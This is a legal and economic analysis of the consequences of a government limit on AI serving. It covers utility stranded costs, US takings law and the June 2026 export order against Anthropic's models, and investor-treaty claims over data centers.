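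Consumer advocates from five states soon complained that FERC's order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, failed to settle who pays for upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan. When supplies ran short, the plan would have cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation. FERC found that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

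Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of the operators submitted new proposals in November. PJM wants to study new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Others would offer flexible users special terms or require them to bring their own capacity. The public has until mid-December to comment, according to RMI, an energy research group. As of early December 2026, a data-center company's obligations still depend heavily on its state and contract.

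In a filing about PJM, the US Department of Energy recommended tracking whether each large project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled," so that regulators can charge the cost of new plants to the customers responsible (quoted in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Such a record would matter more under a serving limit than it does now, because a limit could cause hundreds of cancellations at once. Without the record, utilities and technology companies could argue for years about who had asked for what.

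### What households might pay

Estimates of the cost to households vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Entergy expects the first three plants to raise or lower a customer's monthly bill by about a dollar. Kunkel warned that the same project could cost other customers hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in total.

In a bad case, Meta would leave in 2041 and nobody would need the plants. Entergy's other customers would then owe $273 million in the first year, made up of $107 million of depreciation and $166 million of return. That is about 8 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that Entergy Louisiana was collecting before the project. If every customer's bill rose by the same percentage, a household with a monthly bill of $150 would pay about $12 more a month. If the plants earned or saved three quarters of their cost, the increase would be about $3. The extra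 charge would shrink each year as the plants depreciated.

The nationwide exposure is uncertain but can be roughly estimated. If half of the 36 gigawatts of US data centers under construction depended on new utility plants with the same costs and contract length as Entergy's, the plants would cost $25 billion, and about $15 billion of that would still be unrecovered when the contracts ended. If construction cost twice as much, about $29 billion would be unrecovered. Grid lines would add to the exposure. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed more than $4 billion of data-center connection costs on to their customers in general in 2024.

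In places with competitive power markets, a serving limit could save households money. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of high demand, and its independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of those payments over three annual auctions to existing and expected data centers. Cutting serving would reduce data centers' demand for power and lower future auction prices. Generators would earn less, and households would still owe their share of the cost of any new transmission lines.

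### How the United States paid for stranded power plants in the 1990s

Regulators have handled a much larger loss of this kind before. In the 1990s, the US government and many states opened electricity markets to competition, and customers could buy power for less than some utilities had to charge to recover the cost of their plants, especially nuclear ones. Moody's estimated in 1995 that utilities could be left with about $135 billion in stranded costs (roughly $290 billion in 2026 dollars).

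FERC's Order 888, issued in 1996, required utilities to carry competitors' power on their transmission lines. It also let them charge wholesale customers, such as town-owned utilities, who used those lines to switch suppliers. In simplified form, the charge was:

Stranded cost = (yearly revenue from the customer − yearly market value of the released power) × years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer

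Suppose a town paid a utility $10 million a year for power that the utility could resell for $6 million, and the utility could have expected the town to stay five more years. If it left, the town would owe $20 million, before discounting. If a contract had an end date or a notice period, FERC presumed that the utility had no reasonable expectation of service beyond it. By that reasoning, Entergy could not charge Meta for leaving in 2041.

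Order 888 let utilities recover stranded costs under contracts signed after July 11, 1994, only if the contracts provided for them, because by then FERC had publicly proposed the change. A regulator could likewise refuse to rescue utilities that failed to ask for exit fees once a limit on AI serving was foreseeable.

States dealt with retail customers, who accounted for most of the money at stake. In Pennsylvania, the Philadelphia utility PECO asked for about $7.5 billion and in 1998 won the right to collect $5.26 billion over 12 years. Customers paid this through a transition charge on their bills, whichever electricity supplier they chose. PECO also sold $4 billion of bonds backed by future charges, which let it borrow at a lower rate.

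The same method could reduce the cost of Meta's plants to other customers. If Entergy refinanced the remaining $1.85 billion with 15-year bonds at 5 percent, customers would owe $178 million a year, instead of $273 million in the first year. In total, they would pay about $2.7 billion rather than $3.4 billion. They would still pay for plants they might not need, and Entergy's shareholders would get their money back.

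Some of the losses that customers covered in the 1990s never happened. Gas prices rose in the following decade and made nuclear power more valuable, yet PECO's customers kept paying the transition charge until the end of 2010. Texas avoided part of this problem by postponing the final calculation. Its regulator first expected some utilities to have no stranded costs, then awarded one of them, CenterPoint, $2.3 billion in 2004 after comparing its costs with its plants' market value.

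The reactor that will restart under Microsoft's contract was one of the plants that lost value in the 1990s. Its owner sold it in 1999 for $100 million, of which $77 million was for fuel. A regulator that estimated the loss on Meta's gas plants once and for all on the day a serving limit passed could likewise overestimate it, since other customers might use the plants or the legislature might repeal the limit. If the regulator recalculated the charge every few years, households would pay only for losses that had occurred.

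## Would US owners be entitled to compensation?

The US government could probably halve AI serving without compensating data center owners. Courts have long let governments restrict what businesses do with their property, even when the restriction destroys most of the property's value. An owner would have a better claim if the law closed its campus completely, or paused serving until its chips were obsolete. A company would have the best claim if its federal contract promised to protect it from changes in the law.

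### What counts as a taking

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and the same rule applies to the states. Courts use one of three tests, depending on what the government did.

If officials seize or occupy property, the government must pay even if the loss is small. In 1943 the United States took over a coal company's mine and ran it to avert a nationwide strike, and the U.S. Supreme Court later held that this was a taking. The government would likewise have to pay if it took over a data center to run its own models. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, objects on this ground to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to expropriate AI companies.

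If a regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use, the government must usually compensate the owner. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina for $975,000 in 1986, and two years later the state barred building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a total loss of this kind is a taking unless older property or nuisance law already forbade the use.

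When a regulation destroys only part of a property's value, as most do, courts use the test from *Penn Central* (1978). New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Court weighed how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the rule was more like a seizure or an ordinary regulation. The owner lost the case, partly because it could still earn a return from the station.

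The loss generally has to be large. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, found an 18 percent loss too small and noted that courts had not found takings where the loss was less than 50 percent.

It is unclear whether the total-loss rule covers chips, which are personal property rather than land. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court warned owners of personal property that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use was sale or manufacture for sale. Chip owners could reply that they earn money by running their chips, not by selling them. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) describes a case in which two appeals judges agreed that Massachusetts could not force tobacco companies to disclose their formulas without compensating them. One applied the total-loss rule, but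 the other thought it covered only land.

### The chip, the campus or the company

The percentage an owner has lost depends on what the court counts as the property. The table applies a cut and a pause to the $8.2 billion campus from the earlier example, two years after opening, when it was worth $6.2 billion. The cut halves the campus's serving, and the government takes the scarcity rent. The pause bans all serving for three years. For the pause, we assume that the chips have no other use, keeping them idle costs nothing, and the site regains its full value afterwards.

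| Property the court considers | Loss under the cut | Loss under the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chips that must stand idle | 100% | 100% |
| All the computing equipment | 58% | 100% |
| The whole campus | 56% | 78% |
| A company with ten such campuses and $300bn of other businesses | 10% | 13% |

Courts have resisted treating the restricted part of a property as a separate property, which is what an owner would want a court to do with idle chips. In *Penn Central*, the Court did not treat the air above the station as a separate property. In *Keystone Bituminous Coal* (1987), Pennsylvania required mining companies to leave some coal in the ground to support the surface. The companies argued that the state had taken all of that coal, but the Court compared it with all the coal they could mine and found it was less than 2 percent.

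Under *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), courts consider how the law treats the property, its physical features, and how much its parts add to each other's value. Chips, cooling and power equipment earn money only together, so a court would probably treat the whole campus as one property if one company owned it.

Project finance complicates compensation claims, because different companies often own different parts of a data center. The special-purpose company that leases chips to Anthropic owns little else, while the one behind Meta's Hyperion campus owns buildings and power equipment. A company that holds mainly chips could argue that a pause had taken everything it owned. Courts distrust owners who split up property to strengthen a claim, but these companies were set up to borrow money, before any limit existed.

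### Breweries and gold mines

When Kansas banned the making of alcohol, Peter Mugler's brewery was worth $10,000 for brewing and at most $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because he still owned the building and the state had only forbidden a use that its legislature considered harmful.

The Court took the same view of national restrictions. In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), it upheld a ban on whiskey sales that gave owners no compensation, noting that they had more than seven months to sell their stock. The next year, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey*, it let Congress stop the sale of weak beer immediately. A serving limit that Congress justified by the danger of advanced AI would fit these cases well. A limit meant to protect jobs or hold down electricity prices would fit less well, though it wouldn't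 necessarily be a taking.

The closest precedent is from October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to more useful work. According to the U.S. Court of Claims' decision in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the owners could do only the minimum needed to keep the mines safe and accessible, and anyone who disobeyed risked prison. That court ruled for the owners.

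The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1958. The government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and the majority thought wartime often required people to bear such losses. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the order had taken the use of the mines as surely as a seizure would have.

The result changes if the government stops a business to use its property. During the First World War, officials requisitioned the electricity from a power company at Niagara Falls, which deprived a paper mill of water it had a right to use. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the mill's owner was entitled to compensation. If a serving limit idled private data centers so that a government AI project could have their electricity, owners would cite this case rather than the gold mine case.

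### Developers who own only contracts

Many of the losses from a serving limit would fall on companies that do not own the machines. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from a mill below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the war before the first delivery. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so Omnia received no compensation.

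In *Brooks-Scanlon* a year later, the government took over a buyer's shipbuilding contract and got the ship at its old, low price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the buyer's contract rights. A serving limit would usually resemble *Omnia*, since the government would prevent developers from using their contracts but would not take the benefit for itself.

This leaves a large gap in investors' protection. Suppose the government makes the cut by giving permits to developers instead of auctioning them, so that chip rents collapse. The campus then loses $5.5 billion, compared with $3.5 billion under an auction, but a take-or-pay contract shifts $4.8 billion of that to the developer. The owner bears only the remaining $0.7 billion, which is the fall in the site's value. That is 11 percent of what the campus was worth, too little to support a strong claim. The developer bears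 most of the loss but owns no chips, and a court would probably treat its lost sales as frustrated business.

### Eagle feathers, raisins and bump stocks

Two cases about personal property show the difference between a limit on use and a seizure. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a ban on selling old artifacts that contained eagle feathers, including artifacts they had acquired legally. They could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. The Supreme Court found no taking and called lost future profits a "slender reed" on which to rest a takings claim.

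*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one season, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking, but observed that a limit on production might cost growers just as much without being a physical taking. By the same reasoning, the government would have to pay an owner if it confiscated half of the owner's AI chips, but might not have to if it only prohibited using that half to serve users.

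Aguirre's proposed chips, which stop working until they receive new permission, fall in the gray area between physical takings and regulation. A government that installed its own locks on private chips might be occupying them, as a cable company occupied a landlord's roof in *Loretto* (1982). If the law instead made owners buy and install the locks, as it does with smoke detectors, the requirement would look like ordinary regulation.

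Bans on bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire rapidly, went further than any serving limit would need to. In December 2018 a federal agency classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. The Federal Circuit rejected the owners' claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim against Maryland in 2020, holding that a ban on possession is not a seizure for the state's own use.

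*McCutchen* helps the government less than its outcome suggests. The judges reasoned that federal law already banned machine guns when people bought bump stocks, so the owners never had a full right to keep them. No federal law capped AI serving when companies bought their accelerators. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removed the premise of *McCutchen*.

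### A campus at half load

If the government cuts AI serving and auctions the permits, the owner loses 56 percent of the campus's value. That loss is large enough for a court to take the claim seriously, but the other two *Penn Central* factors mostly favor the government. The owner keeps the campus, runs half of it at a profit and may train models on the rest. The rule applies to every owner, and companies already warn shareholders about new AI regulation.

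Giving owners tradable permits could weaken their claim further. If they received permits and the elasticity of demand was 1, the campus would lose only 8 percent of its value. In *Penn Central*, the city had let the station's owner transfer unused building rights to nearby sites, and the Court counted those rights in the city's favor.

A regulator that closed some campuses and left others open would take a greater legal risk. In the earlier two-campus example, the closed site lost nearly all its value while the open one's value almost doubled. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court wrote that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public should share. The closed site's owner could easily argue that it was bearing such a burden, since its loss had enriched a competitor.

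The government might answer that nobody owns a right to serve AI. That defense worked against the owner of the *Atlantic Star*, a company that had spent about $40 million converting the fishing vessel before Congress effectively barred ships of that size from the Atlantic herring and mackerel fisheries. A trial judge awarded the company $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed the award in 2004 because the company had never owned a right to fish in federal waters. I doubt the defense would work as well against a company challenging a first limit on serving, because a data center runs on its owner's machines, while fish in federal waters are a public resource. It would work better against a company that lost a permit issued under an existing cap.

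### A pause that outlasts the chips

In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote new rules. Landowners argued that the total-loss rule applied because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court disagreed because land regains its value when a ban ends, and it said courts should apply the *Penn Central* test to such cases. It added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

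Chips do not regain their value after a pause. On the two-year-old campus, a three-year pause would use up all three years of the equipment's remaining useful life. The owners' best argument is therefore that the pause is permanent for the equipment, so the Court's reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* does not apply. The gold-mine case has the same weakness as a precedent for the government, because the gold was still in the ground when the order ended in 1945.

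Owners could add that the government encouraged them to build. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any authority to create a licensing requirement for new AI models, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out.

The government's best reply is that the loss in *Mugler*, three quarters of the brewery's value, was also permanent, and the state paid nothing. The government could also argue that owners of fast-ageing equipment always risk losing a few years of income to new rules, and that idle accelerators could still train models or be moved abroad. *Musser* notes another defense, that the government may not owe compensation for property lost in an emergency. After the Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila in 1941 to keep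 them from Japanese forces, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for the terminals.

The government would still be more likely to win a case over a pause, mainly because of the gold mine precedent, but the outcome would be much less certain than for a cut. An owner's chances would be best if the pause also forbade training and export, if the chips belonged to a separate company, and if no customer was still paying for them. If a customer was still paying, the owner would have lost little and the customer would be in Omnia's position.

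A model ban would leave most chip owners with no loss to claim. The banned model's developer could argue that its weights are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). But the developer would still have the weights and could still keep them secret, so it would have lost only the right to sell, like the traders in *Allard*.

### Companies with federal contracts

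A company may have a separate claim if the government broke a promise to it. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this in 1989, and several of the banks then fell short of their capital requirements. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rule but that the government had to pay damages because it had taken on the risk of that change in its contracts with the banks.

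In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to leases on federal property. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina that let them seek permission to explore and drill. A new law then delayed that permission longer than the contracts allowed, and the companies got their money back. They did not have to prove that they would have found oil or even received permission.

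In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. A developer leasing one of them could sue the government for breach if its lease promised that it could serve AI models for the full term, or promised payment if the law changed. A lease that only provided land would not support a claim, because the developer would still have the land.

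The government also has two standard defenses. First, it is generally not liable under a contract when a public and general law happens to make that contract harder to perform. This defense failed in *Winstar*, where the new law was aimed largely at promises regulators had made, but it would be stronger for a limit on all AI serving. Second, most federal purchase contracts let an agency cancel for its own convenience. The supplier then recovers its costs and a profit on work already done, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

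### The court and the amount

Claims against the United States for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury. The owner has six years to sue. The court can award money but cannot strike down a serving limit, so an owner who wants the limit struck down must go to a federal district court. The order of the two suits matters because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a case if the owner already has another suit pending over the same facts.

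Owners challenging a state's limit can sue directly in federal district court. A legal overview of state data-center laws on Mondaq lists another possible claim there, under the Constitution's Contracts Clause, which restricts states from impairing contracts.

For a permanent taking, the owner receives the fall in the property's market value on the day of the taking, plus interest. For a temporary taking, the owner usually receives a fair rent. If the three-year pause were a taking, rent that matched the campus's lost net earnings would be worth $4.8 billion. In a case about contracts the government had cancelled, the U.S. Supreme Court held that compensation is the contract's value at cancellation, not the profits that full performance would have produced. An owner could therefore recover for expected growth only to the extent that the property's market value already reflected it.

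A court would start from what buyers would have paid just before the law. This reduces the problem of choosing a forecast of what would have happened without the limit, but does not remove it. Large data centers rarely change hands, so each side would hire experts to estimate the price.

Owners, tenants and lenders might also dispute who should receive any compensation. The National Law Review advises participants in data-center projects to specify in their contracts who owns and controls any claim for government compensation.

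### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The United States has already forced a company to withdraw its best models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it disagreed with the order but would comply. Its other models stayed available.

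The letter relied on export-control law. It was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export and takes effect without the usual public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China but had never issued one this broad.

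Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation that covers exports for military-intelligence use in specified countries, including Russia and China. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It is doubtful that those provisions cover an AI service. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the authority plausible for the weights, and arguably for dangerous outputs such as instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access is harder to defend. The House had passed a bill that January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered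 it.

On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Commerce whether it had followed the notice process the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce allowed a listed group of organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic restored global access to Fable on July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

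Neither Anthropic nor its customers are known to have claimed compensation. The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order cancelled. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's court complaint, which claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Under *Omnia*, losing such a right to a government order would probably not entitle Legion to compensation.

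Anthropic would have had a weak claim too. The order lasted less than three weeks, the company kept its weights and went on selling other models, and chip owners could still rent out their machines. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The doubts about the order's legality would have complicated a takings claim. Such a claim normally assumes that the government acted within its authority, and the usual remedy for an unlawful order is to cancel it. The Federal Circuit relaxed this rule in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024). It let landlords seek compensation for a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic, even though the Supreme Court had concluded that the agency that imposed the ban probably lacked the power to do so.

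At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad release in July. A company that cooperates in this way might lose a claim, because it is much harder to prove that the government took anything when the company agreed to the request. This is true even if the company agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

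These events also make it harder for owners to say that a later limit surprised them. The administration completed a framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted on that date that even the list of models it covers was unknown. A developer that trains a new model in December 2026 knows that the government may delay or withdraw the model. The owner of a data center financed in 2024 had much less warning, so the owners of two identical campuses could have claims of different strength if they invested at different times.

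## Could foreign investors or owners in other countries claim?

Most foreign investors in US data centers could not bring an international claim over a serving limit, because the countries that supply most of the money have no treaty with the United States that allows one. Singaporean and South Korean investors are covered by such treaties, and many owners of data centers in other countries are covered by similar ones. Investors with treaty protection would probably lose a challenge to a general cap adopted for a serious safety reason. Their chances would be better if a government broke a specific promise, left the status of half-built projects unresolved, or favored local companies in issuing permits.

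### How a claim works

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor claim damages from a country where it has invested if that country breaks an investment treaty. A panel, usually of three arbitrators, hears the case outside that country's courts. It normally awards money and leaves the law in place. At least 2,608 investment treaties were in force at the end of 2023, according to a UN count cited in Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide to treaty claims over data centers. A company cannot use a treaty against its own government, so Microsoft could not bring a treaty claim over a data center in Virginia, but it might over one in Chile.

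Quinn Emanuel is a law firm that represents clients in these disputes, and it marks the guide as advertising, so it has a reason to stress what investors could win. It points out that many treaties protect loans, bonds, leases, permits and grid-connection rights as well as shares. But each claimant must be covered by a treaty and hold an asset which that treaty protects. A bank that lent to a campus is not protected just because the campus's owner is, and some treaties exclude certain kinds of debt.

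Investors usually rely on three protections. A host state must compensate investors if it expropriates their investment, either by seizing it or by passing a measure that destroys nearly all its value (indirect expropriation). The state must also give investors fair and equitable treatment, which rules out arbitrary conduct and can require the state to keep specific promises. And it must treat foreign owners no worse than local ones in a similar position.

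A cap on total serving applies to everyone, so complaints of unequal treatment would mostly concern how permits are allocated. If a government gave each company permits in proportion to what it served the year before, a Korean-owned data center that opened a month before the law would get almost none, while an older American-owned one could keep running. The government could answer that new American-owned data centers also got almost none, which would be a good defense unless officials had made exceptions for some of them.

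Some owners could also claim under a contract with the host state, if the contract provides for arbitration. Mehranvar and Brauch (2026) write in *Beyond Boilerplate* that such contracts often last for decades and lock in commitments on tax and regulation. They work at a Columbia University center that considers investor-state arbitration under treaties beyond repair and would send most disputes to ordinary courts. A government planning a serving limit would have to check its contracts as well as its treaties, because ending a treaty does not cancel a contract.

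### Who could claim against the United States

The United States has investment treaties mainly with smaller economies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* gives an older count of investment treaties with 40 countries and trade agreements with 20. Together, these agreements covered only 21 percent of American direct investment abroad at the end of 2013. The treaties protect investors in both directions, so many of the largest foreign investors in the United States also lack treaty protection.

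| Investors from | Could they claim against the United States? |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait | No |
| Bahrain, Oman | Yes |
| Japan | No |
| Canada | No, apart from old claims filed by mid-2023 |
| Mexico | Only on narrow grounds |
| Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Norway | No |
| Poland, the Czech Republic, Romania, the Baltic states | Yes |
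| Singapore, South Korea | Yes |

The Gulf states signed a framework agreement with the United States in 2012, but it never took effect, according to UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia*, a treaty list kept by the UN's trade and development agency. Japan and the United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which would have allowed investor claims, but the United States withdrew in 2017 before the agreement came into force. SoftBank, a Japanese company and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, therefore has no treaty to invoke.

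Canadians lost their right to claim when a new North American trade agreement replaced NAFTA on July 1, 2020. Investors who already had projects got three more years to bring claims under the old rules, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026). TC Energy, a Canadian pipeline company, sought more than $15 billion under this extension after President Biden revoked the permit for its Keystone XL oil pipeline in January 2021. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because the extension covered only government actions before July 2020.

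Mexican investors can still bring claims, but the new agreement restricts claims for indirect expropriation, as Legal 500's *Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2025) notes. Owners would keep their machines under a serving limit, so the limit would be an indirect expropriation at most.

Treaty coverage is uneven, even among investors in the same company. In October 2025 a group that included Nvidia, Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, agreed to buy the US company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's Temasek were among the funders. If a US limit reduced the company's value, Temasek could try to claim under the US-Singapore trade agreement, while the Kuwaiti and Emirati investors would have only the constitutional claims open to any owner.

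Treaty claims against the United States would therefore be fairly small. A worldwide cut with a government auction would strand an estimated $230–540 billion at existing sites. If three quarters of that were in the United States and investors from treaty countries held 5 percent of the U.S. portion, their losses would come to $9–20 billion. The 5 percent is illustrative, and most of the claims might fail.

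Investors can sometimes get treaty protection by owning a project through a company in a treaty country. *Server wars*, a note on data-center disputes by the law firm White & Case, says this can work in almost any jurisdiction if done before trouble starts. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes. A tribunal dismissed its claim in 2015 because Philip Morris could foresee the dispute when it reorganized. A fund that moved its data centers to a Singaporean company after Congress began debating a serving cap would face the same objection. It would also need real business in Singapore, since many treaties let governments deny protection to shell companies.

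### Data centers in other countries

American companies have much of their overseas AI capacity in places where they have no treaty protection of their own.

| Data center in | Could a US owner claim? | Examples of others who could |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | No | British, French and German owners |
| Saudi Arabia | No | German and Italian owners |
| India | No | Emirati owners, generally after three years in Indian courts |
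| Malaysia | No | Japanese and Singaporean owners |
| Canada | No | Japanese and Singaporean owners |
| France | No | Emirati owners |
| Ireland | No | Almost nobody |
| Chile, Singapore | Yes | Japanese owners |

Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, and Google has committed $15 billion to a site in India. The US has no investment treaty with the UAE, so if the UAE capped serving, Microsoft could bring a treaty claim only if it had held the project through a subsidiary in a country that does have one, such as Britain. In February 2025 the UAE pledged €30–50 billion for a giant AI campus in France and related projects. An old treaty between the two countries would let an Emirati owner claim against France, but the same owner could not bring a treaty claim over an identical campus in Texas.

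Within the EU, investors from one member state can no longer rely on investment treaties with another. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that arbitration clauses in these treaties conflict with EU law, and most members then agreed to end the treaties. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, covers far less than it did because the EU and many European states have left it. Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026) describes the remaining rules as fragmented. Serving AI is not an energy business, so at best that treaty might help the owner of a power plant beside a data center.

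### Specific promises and general laws

Spain is the main example of a government that attracted investors and then changed the terms. A 2007 decree guaranteed renewable-energy producers a fixed price for their power, and foreigners invested about €13 billion. Between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut these payments and then replaced the whole system. Investors brought more than 50 cases under the Energy Charter Treaty and won most of those that tribunals have decided.

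Quinn Emanuel attributes the different results to the kind of promise investors relied on. Investors tended to win if they had a more specific promise, such as a commitment about a named plant, and to lose if they relied only on the general law, as in the *Charanne* and *Isolux* cases of 2016. One group of investors won €101 million in 2018, and the German utility E.ON won €300 million in 2024, though Spain has asked to annul the E.ON award.

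This explanation simplifies the cases. *Charanne* challenged only the first and mildest cuts, and Isolux had invested in late 2012, when more cuts were clearly coming. In *Eiser* (2017), investors won €128 million mainly because Spain had abolished the entire system on which they had built their plants. The award was later annulled because one arbitrator had undisclosed ties to an expert witness, not because of this reasoning. The severity and timing of a change therefore matter as well as promises, and a sudden 50 percent cut in serving would be riskier for a government than a freeze.

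*Data Centers in Dispute* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, raises the possibility that the Spanish principles could also apply if governments withdraw tax breaks or cheap power from data centers. The principles fit a serving limit less well. If a government promises a campus low taxes for 20 years and then halves AI serving, the owner still gets the low tax rate but earns less. To base a claim on the promise, the owner would need to show that the government had also promised something about how much the campus could serve.

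### A moratorium and a revoked permit

In 2010 the American company Windstream signed a 20-year contract to sell power from a planned offshore wind farm in Ontario. The province put a moratorium on offshore wind the following February, saying it needed more scientific research. Windstream claimed C$475 million from Canada under NAFTA.

The tribunal found nothing unfair in the moratorium itself but ruled that Ontario's conduct afterwards broke the treaty, according to IISD's *NAFTA tribunal orders Canada to pay U.S. wind power developer* (2017), a case report by a Canadian research institute. Ontario did little of the research it had called necessary, and it left Windstream for years with a contract the company could neither perform nor renegotiate. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay C$25.2 million in damages, about 5 percent of the claim.

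Ontario never lifted the moratorium, and its power agency ended the contract in 2020. Windstream then brought a second case for at least C$284.7 million, arguing that the project was now a total loss. A tribunal rejected the entire case in an award corrected in April 2026.

The first Windstream award suggests that if a government halts unfinished campuses under an AI freeze and promises to issue permits under rules still to be written, it would be safer from claims if it wrote those rules promptly. If it quickly refused a project a permit, the owner could at least cancel orders and sell the land.

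Peru lost a case because it singled out one project. In 2007 it authorized Bear Creek, a Canadian company, to acquire a silver mine near the Bolivian border, then revoked the authorization in 2011 after violent local protests. The tribunal called this an indirect expropriation (IISD, *Bear Creek v. Peru*, 2018). Officials had revoked the authorization without hearing the company, which could no longer lawfully do anything with the project. Peru argued that it had acted for public security, but the tribunal allowed only the exceptions written into the trade agreement and found that Peru had not relied on any of them in its revocation decree.

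A regulator that withdrew one data center's serving license after neighbors complained would be in much the same position as Peru in *Bear Creek*. The case would do little to help owners if the law instead halved every license.

### Cigarettes and the right to regulate

*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) is the best precedent for a government that limits serving because it considers AI dangerous. Uruguay required health warnings on 80 percent of the front and back of every cigarette pack. It also allowed only one version of each brand, which forced Philip Morris to withdraw seven of its 13 products. The company said that Uruguay had expropriated those seven products.

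The tribunal compared the loss with the whole Uruguayan business and found no expropriation because that business was still profitable. It also held, as a separate and sufficient reason, that a state owes no compensation for a measure that protects public welfare if the state acts in good faith, does not discriminate and keeps the measure proportionate to its aim.

On the first ground, a developer that lost its best model but still sold others would struggle to prove expropriation. The owner of the two-year-old campus would also struggle under a cut with a government auction, because the campus would still be worth $2.7 billion of its original $6.2 billion. An owner whose site closed completely would lose about 94 percent and pass this test, but might still lose on the second ground. The United States defeated a $970 million claim by the Canadian company Methanex on that ground in 2005. California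 had banned a fuel additive that polluted groundwater, and Methanex made one of the additive's ingredients.

Philip Morris also argued that Uruguay's measures went against its expectations as an investor. The tribunal replied that a seller of harmful products should expect stricter rules, and that a government may be the first in the world to try a measure. The first country to cap AI serving could quote that passage in its defense.

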